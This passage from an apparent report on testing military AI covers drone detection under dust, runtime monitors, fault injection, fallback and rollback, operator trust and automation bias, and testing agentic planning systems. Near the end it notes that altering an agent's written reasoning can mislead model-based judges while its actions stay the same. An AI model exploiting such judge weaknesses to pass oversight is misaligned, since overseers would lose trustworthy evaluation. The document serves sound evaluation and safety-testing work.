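| Execution assurance | Interrupt the radio link during the switch to radar | Share of switches that still finish |
| Retesting | Repeat the original patrols after recovery | Recall in each condition compared with the baseline |

The final report, SERC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2025), organises the method into nine elements in three phases (resilience planning, resilient response and human-AI teaming). It leaves threshold values for future research, so a programme that adopts FAIREST gets a list of things to test but must set its own thresholds, such as how many minutes the drone may take to raise an alert.

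Engineers run these tests by injecting faults. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) shows how to do this systematically, although its testbed is a six-part software system built around language models and has no military task. The study used 23 scenarios, such as slowing responses in steps of 200 milliseconds, and ran each 100 times with and without each candidate remedy. It measured how many components the fault reached, what share of simultaneous requests it affected, and how long detection and recovery took.

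Running every scenario without the remedy is essential because some faults disappear by themselves. If dust usually clears within ten minutes, a recovery in a drone's recall after ten minutes does not show that its fallback works. By the zero-failure rule, 100 successful recoveries in 100 trials are enough to demonstrate at least 97 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, but only for the fault as the engineers injected it.

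### The simulated minefield

The FAIREST team demonstrated its method in a simulation of several agents crossing a minefield in reduced visibility. The agents encountered fewer mines with the FAIREST strategy than with the degraded model. SERC's summary doesn't give the number of crossings or the size of the difference, so it supports only the direction of the result.

The number of crossings matters because chance strongly affects how many mines the agents hit. Suppose they hit an average of four mines per crossing with the degraded model and three with the new strategy. If hits are independent random events, testers would need about 55 crossings with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

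A degraded model that carries on regardless is also a weak baseline. Following a simple rule such as "halt when visibility drops below 500 metres" would reduce mine strikes too. A more demanding trial would compare the strategy with that rule. It would also count needless halts in clear air and measure how much longer the crossing took, because a strategy could otherwise succeed just by stopping often.

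Even thousands of crossings in a simulation like this cannot show how often a monitor would recognise real dust. The simulation's designers decide what reduced visibility looks like, and a monitor can do well by recognising their version. Real dust may also come with vibration and a poor radio link. The simulation does not show how long soldiers would take to believe an alert unless they take part in it. Meno also led a competition in which seven student teams charted routes through a simulated minefield, and SERC's *Trusted AI Systems Engineering Challenge* (2025) lists tests of recovery as a subject for later research.

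### Alarms based on labelled outcomes

The National Academies committee describes runtime monitors that check AI components for degradation, and tests in which engineers cause a model to fail and check whether the monitor detects it. The most direct kind of monitor compares the model's answers with the correct ones. Suppose the drone's model also sorts the vehicles it finds into military and civilian, and is right 95 per cent of the time. Analysts check 100 of its answers and raise an alarm if at least ten are wrong.

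If the errors are independent and each answer has a probability p of being wrong, the chance of an alarm is one minus the chance of nine or fewer errors:

P(alarm) = 1 − Σ C(100, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to 9

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 100 answers are wrong. At 95 per cent accuracy, p is 0.05 and the chance of a false alarm is about 3 per cent. If accuracy falls to 85 per cent, p is 0.15 and the alarm detects the fall about 94 per cent of the time. Analysts can move the threshold to make one kind of error less likely, but this makes the other more likely.

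| Errors needed for an alarm | False alarms at 95% accuracy | Falls to 85% caught |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13% | 99% |
| 10 | 3% | 94% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 84% |

The 3 per cent false-alarm rate applies to a single check. A unit that checks a new batch every week for a year has a 77 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, even if accuracy never changes. Smaller losses are harder to catch. If accuracy falls only to 92 per cent, the same alarm sounds in 28 per cent of checks. Testers should therefore state how large a fall the monitor is meant to catch, how often it runs and how many false alarms the unit will tolerate in a year.

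### Why labels are scarce

Few units have 100 checked answers every week. To label an image, somebody has to find out what was on the road, and a person looking at an image taken in dust may do no better than the model. Confirmation of whether a pick-up carried troops may come from another source days later, or may never come.

Vehicles the model misses take especially long to find. If one image in 200 contains a vehicle, a person must look through 20,000 images to find 100 vehicles, which takes about 28 hours at five seconds an image. Checking only the model's reports is much quicker, but it reveals only false alarms. In the earlier daylight and dust example, someone who did this would see the fall in precision from 90 to 80 per cent but not the fall in recall from 90 to 40 per cent.

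Scarce labels also delay the alarm. At ten labels a week, a batch of 100 takes ten weeks to collect. If accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent halfway through, the batch includes results from before and after the fall, and the alarm has only about a 55 per cent chance of sounding when the batch is complete.

A unit can create labels by parking its own truck in a known place and flying past it. A few passes are enough to detect a large fall in recall. With 20 passes on different days, an alarm set to trigger at five or more misses would do so about 4 per cent of the time if recall were still 90 per cent, and almost certainly if recall had fallen to 40 per cent. But the unit's own truck may be easier to find than an opponent's truck under a net, so these passes are better for revealing a change than for estimating recall against the opponent.

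### Alarms without labels

Other monitors work without ground truth. An input monitor compares field images with the training images, for example by brightness, contrast or sharpness. A confidence monitor checks whether the model's average confidence has moved away from its usual level.

| Monitor | What it can miss | What it can flag needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Troops who start to use white pick-ups, because the images look the same as before | Red soil that does not affect detection |
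| Confidence | Errors that the model makes with high confidence | Difficult images that the model still classifies correctly |
| Labelled outcomes | Small losses, and any loss since the last batch | A chance run of errors |

The experimental Air Force targeting program would have passed a check on average confidence, because its confidence was 90 per cent even though its accuracy was about 25 per cent. Disagreement among the models in an ensemble is a better warning, though the models may all make the same mistake.

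Input monitors can raise needless alarms because large samples make even trivial changes statistically significant. Suppose training images have an average brightness of 100 on a camera's scale, with a standard deviation of 20. The average of 10,000 independent field images would have a standard error of 20/√10,000, or 0.2, so a change of half a unit would be significant although it almost certainly makes no difference to detection. If the 10,000 images are really 100 scenes filmed 100 times each, the standard error is closer to 2, and the same change would not be significant. Engineers should instead set the alarm at the brightness where stress tests showed recall becomes unacceptable.

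A unit can use an input monitor to decide when analysts should check the system's answers. For example, a monitor might raise an alarm in 90 per cent of weeks with a harmful change and 20 per cent of normal weeks, with each alarm prompting analysts to check 100 answers. If the monitor and the analysts' check err independently, together they catch about 85 per cent of drops in accuracy to 85 per cent, with false alarms in about 0.6 per cent of normal weeks. The analysts also have nothing to label in four out of five normal weeks. However, they check nothing in weeks without an alarm, so a change that does not affect the images goes unnoticed in those weeks unless they also check some answers at random.

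### Finding the cause

Engineers can replay stored images after a patrol to tell a bad model from a dirty lens, but during the patrol the system or its operator has only minutes to do so. Zeng, Lourentzou and colleagues (2025), in *FAIR*, tested whether software could find the causes of degradation automatically in a factory setting, where models predicted the quality of printed electronic circuits from sensor readings. The models ran on five small computers and a cloud server.

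The researchers varied seven hazards, listed in the table below. Six had three levels, including "none", and noise had two, which gives 3⁶ × 2, or 1,458 combinations. They ran five tasks for each combination, 7,290 in total, with hazards in at most two of the five. They trained a neural network to identify the causes of degradation from each computer's load, temperature, memory use and network traffic, and from the accuracy of the quality models. They compared it with simpler methods, including a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

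The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Hazard | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Failed or contaminated sensors | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Sensor noise | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Shift in the inputs | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Unbalanced classes | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Faulty models | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Failed computers | Not reported | 0.92 |
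| Failed communication channels | Not reported | 0.91 |

Noise was the hardest cause to identify, which matters for a drone whose ageing camera produces noisy images. The overall results are also better than a field unit could expect, because the diagnosis used the models' accuracy, precision and F1 score as inputs. A drone can measure its computer's temperature in flight, but it cannot calculate these scores without labels. The experiment always had labels because the researchers had expanded 95 real samples into a large artificial dataset and generated the correct answers themselves.

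The experiment's evidence on recovery is weaker still. In one demonstration, the system replaced corrupted data with clean data from a similar machine, and its F1 score returned to 82 per cent of its earlier level after about 11 minutes. But data from another machine contain little information about the circuits the faulty machine is printing. The equivalent for the drone would be feeding its model video of a different road. In the other demonstration, the system replaced faulty models with those of a similar machine, which restored 90 per cent of the earlier score in about 12 minutes. Replacing the model is closer to what a military unit could do if it had a spare.

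Zeng and colleagues also propose a measure called recovery efficiency, the share of a failure's duration spent on repair, and treat a higher value as better. If the drone's monitor raises the alarm after ten minutes and the switch to radar takes another five, recovery efficiency is 5/15, or 33 per cent. If the switch takes 20 minutes instead, recovery efficiency rises to 20/30, or 67 per cent, although the drone has performed badly for twice as long. Testers should report the times to detection and repair separately.

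*Robust Analysis for Resilient AI System* (Wang, Jin and Kang, 2025), a later analysis of data from the same testbed, left out every case with a failed computer or communication channel, because any such failure had stopped the AI system completely. The original paper describes moving tasks to another computer but does not demonstrate it. The experiment therefore shows that software can identify these failures but does not show that the system can survive them. The later analysis used a form of regression that gives extreme results less weight, and it predicted computing time and F1 scores better than two alternatives. This method helps to estimate the usual effect of a hazard, but testers of resilience also need to report the extreme runs, because those may be the ones in which the mission fails.

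Diagnosis is worthwhile only if it saves more repair time than it takes. Suppose a drone's sudden loss of recall has a 60 per cent chance of coming from a dirty lens and a 40 per cent chance of coming from a faulty update. Cleaning the lens takes 20 minutes and restoring the old software takes five. If the crew restores the software first and cleans the lens only if that fails, the average repair takes 5 + 0.6 × 20, or 17 minutes. With a perfect diagnosis, it takes 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5, or 14 minutes, plus the time for the diagnosis, so a diagnosis that takes longer than three minutes lengthens the average repair.

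### How much degradation a system can tolerate

Each resilience curve describes one disturbance. *Resilience Quantification and Its Support for Operational Resilience* (Matei and Zhenirovskyy, 2026) proposes a measure that covers many combinations of degradation. The measure rates each kind of degradation from 0 (none) to 1 (complete failure). The resilience capacity is the set of all combinations under which the system still meets every requirement, and the volume of that set is a score between 0 and 1.

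For the drone, one axis might be the share of contrast lost to dust and the other the share of images lost on the radio link. If the patrol succeeds as long as the two add up to no more than 0.5, the tolerable combinations form a triangle with an area of 0.5 × 0.5 / 2, or 0.125. If a better design raises the limit to 1, the area grows to 0.5, four times as large.

The researchers applied the idea to a simulated factory line with about 110 machines. They could not check every combination of worn machines, so they trained a classifier to predict which ones the line could tolerate. They then used the classifier to choose further combinations to check, near the boundary between tolerable and intolerable ones. With 1,281 checks, the classifier was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a baseline that chose combinations at random. With 2,561 checks, it was right 90 per cent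 of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the baseline.

Most of the remaining errors are dangerous ones, in which a classifier accepts an intolerable combination. The paper's tables appear to swap true and predicted classes, because the class sizes vary between tables even though the test cases were split evenly between tolerable and intolerable. With the classes switched back, the better classifier recognised 99 per cent of tolerable combinations but also accepted about 19 per cent of intolerable ones.

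Two of the method's assumptions also fit a learned model poorly. To reduce the number of checks, Matei and Zhenirovskyy assume that a system which copes with a given degradation copes with any milder one. This is reasonable for worn machines, but a learned model can fail in mild conditions after succeeding in harsher ones. The volume also gives all combinations equal weight, so a drone could score higher by tolerating a loss of contrast that never occurs on its route. Testers could correct this by weighting each combination by how often they expect it.

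### Fallback and rollback

When a monitor raises an alarm, the quickest remedy is usually to switch to a fallback, such as a radar search. Recovery requires every step to succeed. If the monitor catches 94 per cent of degradations, the switch succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the radar works 90 per cent of the time, the drone recovers in 80 per cent of cases (0.94 × 0.95 × 0.90). A radar that nobody has used for months may have a fault, so crews need to exercise the fallback regularly.

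A fallback can also create a new failure. If the drone switches to radar whenever visibility drops below 500 metres and back whenever it rises above 500, gusts of dust could make it switch every few seconds and search properly with neither. Engineers can prevent this by setting different limits, for example switching to radar below 500 metres and back only above 800. The switching logic is ordinary software, so they can also check it with formal methods, which the Department of Defense describes in its guidebook as mathematically rigorous techniques that complement physical testing. A proof might establish that no sequence of alarms leaves both the model and the radar switched off, though it would not show that the alarms are correct.

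In a rollback, engineers restore an earlier version of the model or its software. This fixes a faulty update but doesn't help against dust, because the old model has the same weakness. It can also produce a combination that nobody has tested. If the camera's software has changed since the old model was in service, the model will receive images with different colours or sharpness from those in its tests. Rolling back both may remove a security fix. The crew therefore needs a record of which versions worked together. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), a workshop report with key points partly generated by Google's Gemini, likewise treats fallbacks, alerts and the disabling of models as things engineers should be able to trace and audit.

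### Retraining

If the environment has changed for good, neither remedy is enough, and engineers have to retrain the model. A retrained model can forget old conditions, and it can also miss the same things the old model missed. Suppose a unit collects new training images by saving each image in which the drone reports a vehicle. In dust, the old model finds 40 per cent of vehicles, probably the easiest ones to detect, and the other 60 per cent never enter the new training set. Worse, if engineers add the images without a report and label them all "no vehicle", they teach the new model to miss the same vehicles. Someone has to search those images for missed vehicles before retraining.

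The monitor may need changes too. A new model has its own usual level of confidence, so an alarm set for the old one may sound constantly or not at all. If the new model works well on red soil, an input monitor that still flags red soil as unusual will send the drone to its fallback unnecessarily.

### How much to retest after an update

The Department of Defense guidebook calls for ongoing evaluation as developers refine a model. For ten conditions, the cautious approach of repeating every test after each update would take the 320 patrols calculated earlier, or 80 days at four patrols a day. A programme that updates its model every month could never finish testing one version before the next was ready. Meanwhile, units would keep flying the old version, which may be more dangerous than a new version that is only partly tested.

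Engineers can reduce the work by running the old and new models on the same labelled images. Suppose the new model finds 70 vehicles that the old one missed but misses 40 that the old one found. The total rises from 1,800 to 1,830 out of 2,000, but if 35 of those 40 are in snow, the update has damaged detection in snow, and the live patrols should start there. This comparison needs no new labels and can run overnight, but it covers only the conditions in the stored images.

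The extent of live testing can then depend on what changed.

| Change | Main danger | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New detection threshold | Too many false alarms or misses | Stored images, then a check of the operator's workload |
| New camera software or compressed model | Different answers to the same scene | Comparison on stored images, hardware in the loop, a few patrols in the hardest conditions |
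| Retrained model | Losses in any condition | The full independent test dataset, the monitor and fallback, patrols in every condition critical to the mission |
| New task | Earlier results no longer apply | A new mission analysis and operational test |

A programme can also release an update to a few drones first and compare them with the rest of the fleet on the same roads. This limits the damage from a bad update and, if people label enough of the results, produces evidence under real conditions.

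Frequent retesting makes it more likely that an unreliable version will pass by luck. If developers submit ten versions in turn, each with a reliability of 95 per cent or less, the chance that at least one passes the 32-patrol test by luck is as high as 88 per cent. The same problem arises with stored images when developers learn their score after every attempt and adjust the model accordingly. Testers can limit the number of attempts, reveal only whether a version passed, and replace part of the independent test dataset with newly labelled field images after each update.

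## Operators working with a degraded system

When a monitor raises an alarm, the fallback is often a person. The drone's operator takes over the search, or the convoy's commander orders a manual sweep. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, a summary of a conference session in Seoul, that testers should treat the person as a component of the system. Many designs assume that a human will correct the machine's errors, but testers generally don't check this assumption effectively. They also often ignore the opposite case, in which a human overrules a machine that was right.

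Whatever degrades the model usually makes the operator's task harder too, so people tend to take over when conditions are worst. Dust that hides a truck from the model also hides it from an operator watching the same video. The operator's workload can rise at the same time. Suppose one operator supervises four drones, and each needs a person to take over 5 per cent of the time. If the handovers were independent, two or more would coincide 1.4 per cent of the time. If the same dust causes all of them, all four coincide 5 per cent of the time.

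### Automation bias, disuse and calibrated trust

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, and disuse is rejecting the output when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as an example of disuse. In 1988 the ship's crew shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the paper, the combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

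An operator's trust in a system is calibrated when they rely on it as much as its performance in the current conditions justifies. Testers can measure this by recording the operator's first judgement of each image, then their final decision after seeing the model's answer. The invented results below are for 100 images in clear air and 100 in dust.

| Outcome | Model | Operator | Clear air | Dust |
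|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct use | Right | Accepts | 81 | 54 |
| Disuse | Right | Rejects | 9 | 6 |
| Automation bias | Wrong | Accepts | 3 | 28 |
| Correct rejection | Wrong | Rejects | 7 | 12 |

The model's accuracy falls from 90 per cent in clear air to 60 per cent in dust, but the share of its answers that the operator accepts barely changes, from 84 to 82 per cent. The operator's trust is poorly calibrated, and the share of wrong answers that they accept rises from 30 to 70 per cent.

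Matching the acceptance rate to the model's accuracy would not be enough. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, points out that agreement with an AI does not show whether the person was correct. An operator who rejected 40 of the 100 dusty answers at random would be right about 52 times, less often than the model alone.

Let a be the model's accuracy, d the share of its right answers that the operator rejects, and c the share of its wrong answers that the operator rejects. If rejecting a wrong answer always produces the right one, then:

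team accuracy = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c

The operator improves on the model only if the share of cases where they correct an error, (1 − a)c, is greater than the share where they reject a right answer, ad. The operator above lowers accuracy from 90 to 88 per cent in clear air but raises it from 60 to 66 per cent in dust. The formula also shows why a system with 95 per cent reliable AI may perform worse than one with 90 per cent reliable AI, as Helmer and colleagues warn. If operators of the first system correct 10 per cent of its errors and reject 3 per cent of its right answers, the team's accuracy is 93 per cent. If operators of the second correct 70 per cent of errors and reject 1 per cent of right answers, it is 96 per cent.

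On a real patrol the drone sends only alerts, so when the model misses a truck, the operator has nothing to accept or reject. Testers need to count these errors of omission separately, by placing trucks that the model is likely to miss and recording whether the operator finds them without an alert.

### When the aid gets worse during the task

In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) analysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. In one experiment, the researchers told participants that the adviser had been right 90 per cent of the time. Its accuracy stayed at that level for 40 ships, dropped without warning to 70, 50 or 30 per cent for the next 40, and then returned to 90. After each ship, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the next piece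 of advice would be right. Across the experiments, their estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind the adviser's actual accuracy.

A simple learning rule describes this lag:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. The version that fitted best overall combines a slow and a fast estimate, and switches to the fast one when the two differ widely. In the group whose adviser's accuracy dropped to 50 per cent, the slow estimate's learning rate averaged 0.02. At that rate alone, someone who started out expecting 90 per cent accuracy would on average still expect 83 per cent after ten ships and 68 per cent after 40.

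Smaller drops in accuracy were harder to learn. In the group whose adviser's accuracy fell to 70 per cent, a model with no learning best described 47 per cent of the participants for whom the analysis gave a clear result. These students were shown the correct answer after every ship. A drone operator may wait days for it, so operators in the field probably take longer to learn that a system has become less accurate.

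*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports measures of people's behaviour as well as their beliefs. The study analysed data from 80 online participants, who judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange, saw an adviser's answer and could then change their own. For half of them, the adviser's reliability fell from 100 to 50 per cent in five steps, and for the others it rose. The table shows how strongly each measure varied with the adviser's reliability. Partial eta squared is the share of variation that an effect explains after excluding variation explained by other effects.

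| Measure | Followed the adviser's reliability? | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to the adviser's answer | Yes | 0.07 |
| Stated trust | No | 0.006 |
| Accuracy of final answers | Yes | 0.27 |

In the group with the declining adviser, switching fell by about three percentage points per step, or 15 points in all, while the adviser's reliability fell by 50 points. Even that decline in switching was only borderline statistically significant. By the last step the advice was no better than a coin toss, and following it made participants' answers worse.

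Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, ran a similar experiment with 80 participants and showed them the right answer after every trial. Even with this feedback, trust did not follow reliability. Participants who started with a perfect adviser trusted it more throughout than the other group did, and their accuracy depended more on its reliability (a partial eta squared of about 0.04, calculated from the published F value). A unit that first flies its drone in clear weather could similarly keep its high initial trust when it later flies in dust.

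*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for this bias was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Results from military participants therefore deserve more weight than results from online workers judging coloured squares, who have little reason to check advice carefully.

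### Cadets and sailors

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. Cadets had ten or seven seconds, then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

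In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. For trials in which the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds. The study reports that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures almost certainly overstate disuse. The study counts people as rejecting advice if they kept their first answer, and the number of trials suggests that this includes cases where the first answer already agreed with the advice.

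Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so the label was unrelated to accuracy. A cadet who relied on such a label in the same way in the field would trust a drone in dust because it had passed tests in clear air.

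The adviser in this experiment did not get worse partway through. The results also cannot establish that training explains the cadets' advantage, because the cadets knew more about AI than the public did and got more practice trials right (77 per cent against 52 per cent).

An operator's performance can degrade while the aid's does not. For *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) kept awake for more than 24 hours 36 active-duty US military personnel who had trained to find threats in sonar images of the sea floor. The participants searched once without an aid, while alert, and three times with software that highlighted possible targets but missed some and flagged false ones.

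Participants using the aid maintained their accuracy as they tired, but they trusted it less, although it had not changed. Their confidence also became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and the Navy uses such confidence ratings to decide what to send to confirm or neutralise a threat. Nobody searched without the aid while tired, so the study doesn't show that the aid prevented a loss of accuracy. But it suggests that a trial with rested operators could overstate how well they would judge their own answers at the end of a long watch.

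### Warnings, confidence displays and training

None of these experiments warned participants when the aid got worse, so they do not show how much an alert from a runtime monitor would help. Frequent false alerts could make people ignore the monitor. Smith and colleagues cite a simulated drone task in which people responded less well to alerts from a system that gave many false ones. Even a good monitor can give many false alerts. If it gives an alert in 90 per cent of dusty patrols and 5 per cent of clear ones, and one patrol in 20 is dusty, slightly more than half of its alerts are false.

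*The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* describes software that would suit the missing experiment. Researchers can use it to lower an aid's reliability during a run and to force a handover between the automation and the operator.

Some evidence supports showing operators the model's confidence. In the experiment in *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants who saw the AI's confidence followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while reflecting on their own confidence made no significant difference. Such a display helps only if the confidence is accurate in the conditions where the system is being used. A confidence display on the Air Force's "confidently wrong" targeting program would have misled anyone who relied on it.

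Explaining an automated adviser's reasoning to operators has produced mixed results. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with help from an adviser that was right 80 per cent of the time. More detail about the adviser's reasoning made decisions faster but no more accurate. Letting participants choose when to see the detail didn't improve accuracy either. A pooled analysis of the team's work with this task found a benefit from more detail. However, earlier studies cited in the paper found that more detail can also make people agree with the advice too readily, and that it does not offset high time pressure, which is common in a handover.

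The best evidence on training and experience comes from a study of people at work rather than an experiment. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) examined how British air traffic controllers use their tools and found that they worked safely although the tools were not dependable in all circumstances. Controllers knew where the tools failed and had learned workarounds through daily use and from colleagues. Retraining a model may make such knowledge out of date, because it can suddenly change the conditions in which the model fails, for example from dust to snow.

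### What testers have to measure

In its manual on AI, the Department of Defense requires every test strategy to include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. The table lists some of the items that operational testers must evaluate, with a possible measure of each for the drone.

| Item in the manual | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Users can predict and interpret the system's actions, even outside its expected envelope | Share of patrols in which operators correctly judge beforehand whether the model will cope |
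| Users recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it | Share of unannounced faults noticed, and seconds until the right response |
| Confidence exists between user and system | Change in acceptance rate compared with change in the model's accuracy |
| Instructions and resources are adequate | Results for crews who have had only the standard instructions |

The wording on confidence is weak because a crew with complete confidence in a drone that fails in dust would satisfy it. A questionnaire would not reveal the problem, because trust and behaviour are only loosely related. *Transparent systems, opaque results* notes that lower reliability may reduce people's trust in an aid without reducing their compliance with it.

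Human trials are also small. Helmer and colleagues note that testers may run an AI model on a massive number of cases but can often recruit only tens of people, and no validated simulation can replace them. If 20 operators each notice an unannounced fault, the zero-failure rule supports a detection rate of at least 86 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Testers cannot simply repeat the trial with the same 20 operators, because they would now expect a fault.

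### Finding interaction hazards before a trial

With so few participants, testers need to know in advance which interactions are most likely to go wrong. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose a five-step method. Analysts draw the person's and the machine's activities side by side, mark each point where information passes between them, apply a general list of failures to each point, adapt the list to the system, and trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

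At each point, analysts ask whether the person uses the output as the designer intended, misuses it, abuses it or ignores it. They also examine the machine's behaviour, including its accuracy, its stability under small changes in input and its robustness near the edge of its operating envelope. STPA also traces unsafe feedback and commands, but this method gives analysts a ready-made list of ways an AI's output can fail the person who receives it.

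The paper's command-and-control example is a fictional air traffic control system. An aircraft requests an unplanned landing, and an AI recommends where to fit it into the landing sequence. If the controller cannot understand the recommendation in time, the analysts consider that the controller may accept it anyway, or may start ignoring the AI after several such cases. They trace this problem to two possible causes, which are data near the edge of the operating envelope and a recommendation that keeps changing in response to small changes in input. Their suggested remedies include a notice near the edge of the envelope, training in when to trust the AI, and monitoring for unusual patterns of acceptance.

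A real incident from December 2023 inspired the example. A controller with a high workload missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency. The method has less support, since Larwood and colleagues offer one invented case and no comparison with other methods. It helps testers turn a vague worry about trust into a scenario they can run. For the drone, testers could make alerts flicker on and off in thin dust and record whether operators stop looking at them.

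### When a human in the loop is enough

The air traffic controllers show that people can keep work safe with imperfect tools, and the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did. But the experiments with aids that became less reliable show that people adjust slowly and incompletely, even when they see the correct answer after every trial. A human in the loop should therefore not be assumed to be a sufficient mitigation. It can be sufficient for a particular failure if the person has a way to notice the failure, information that the failure has not degraded, and enough time and authority to act.

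The convoy's commander would often fail this test, because the commander watches video from the same camera as the model and dust impairs both. If the search fails, the commander has about eight seconds to get the first truck to start braking, given its 60-metre gap and its stopping distance. A dust alarm from a separate sensor and a longer gap between the vehicles would give the commander a realistic chance of stopping the truck in time.

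Operators' authority matters because some can reject individual answers but cannot switch off the system. In the air traffic example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), controllers can accept, override or modify each recommendation, while supervisors decide whether to deactivate the AI. A drone operator who can only dismiss alerts one at a time cannot stop relying on a model that has become useless in dust.

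The earlier comparison of mitigations assumed that a trained commander recognises dust 60 per cent of the time. A trial with unannounced dust and tired crews could replace that assumption with a measured rate. Until such a trial is run, analysts should include zero in the range they use for the commander's contribution.

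## Testing generative and agentic systems

The drone's model and the convoy's camera model each answer a fixed question about an image. Military staffs now also want software that writes plans or carries out tasks. A generative model produces text, images or code in reply to a request. An agent is a generative model with memory, tools such as databases and message systems, and a control loop that lets it work towards a goal in steps. For example, headquarters might tell an agent to plan the supply convoy's next trip. The agent looks up the weather, mine reports and road conditions, compares routes and drafts an order for the commander.

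### The gap in the manual

The Department of Defense limited its 2024 manual on AI largely to supervised learning, which it considers the most mature area for operational testing. The department promises to add generative AI, reinforcement learning and other advanced types when test procedures for them mature, but it had not amended the manual by July 2026. Testers of the route-planning agent therefore have no manual for this kind of AI, but they must still follow the general rules for operational tests, which require a mission-based risk assessment.

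Parts of the existing manual would still be useful. It requires testers to characterise emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody designed into the system. Its treatment of randomness is less useful, because it covers training runs that produce different models from the same data, whereas the convoy's commander has one model that can produce two different plans for the same trip.

Other guidance had not filled the gap by the end of 2025. The developmental test guidebook also lists emergent behaviour as something to test, and CSIAC (2025) sought volunteers in its slides to work on a second version. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) concluded that the Pentagon needs to update its test policies for weapons in general.

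The Department of War launched Agent Network in June 2026. Its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask how much confidence in such systems current test methods can justify.

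In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, chief AI scientist Heidy Khlaaf argues that four commercial models under Pentagon contracts would probably fail to meet the usual thresholds for critical military systems. She bases this on public evaluation results, which do not show how the models would perform in a particular mission.

### Why earlier test methods fit poorly

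Precision and recall require a correct label for every case. Testers can label whether a truck is on the road, but a route-planning task may have no single correct answer because several routes may suit the convoy. Testers then need another standard for judging answers, called an oracle. This might be a panel of officers with a list of criteria, or a second language model that applies the same list (a model-based judge). Officers are slow, and model-based judges are unreliable. Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark in which no judge did well on every type of task, and a study in which rewording the criteria without changing their meaning altered the verdicts. In another study, changes to an agent's written reasoning raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent, although the agent's actions stayed the same. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend model-based judges for exploring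 and sorting results rather than for certification.

A judge can also hide part of a decline. Suppose it approves 95 per cent of sound plans and 40 per cent of unsound ones. If the share of sound plans falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the judge's approval rate falls only from 84 to 73 per cent. Testers can correct for this:

share of sound plans = (approval rate − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40)

To use the formula, testers need to have officers grade a sample of plans, then use those grades to measure the judge's two rates. They need to repeat this when the agent changes, because the judge may make different errors on a new style of plan.

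Language models can give different answers to the same request, even at settings that users expect to remove randomness. One agent might always succeed at eight tasks in ten and always fail at the other two, while another has an 80 per cent chance of success on each task. Both average 80 per cent, but the commander can avoid assigning the first agent the two tasks it fails, while the second could fail at any task. Testers can tell the agents apart only by running each task several times. The second agent would succeed in all five runs of a given task 33 per cent of the time.

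If a programme uses a commercial model, the vendor may replace that model with a new version, which carries the same risk of new failures as retraining. An agent's behaviour can also change without a new version, for example when someone edits its instructions or adds a tool, or when its memory accumulates records of earlier missions.

Because agents choose their own actions, testers also struggle to decide which cases are alike. In an example from Richard and colleagues, an agent proposes to reassign two units. One is a maintenance unit moving between support areas. The other is screening the main attack, and reassigning it would leave the attack unprotected when it starts an hour later. A tester who samples one case from each category might class both as "unit reassignments" and examine only the harmless one.

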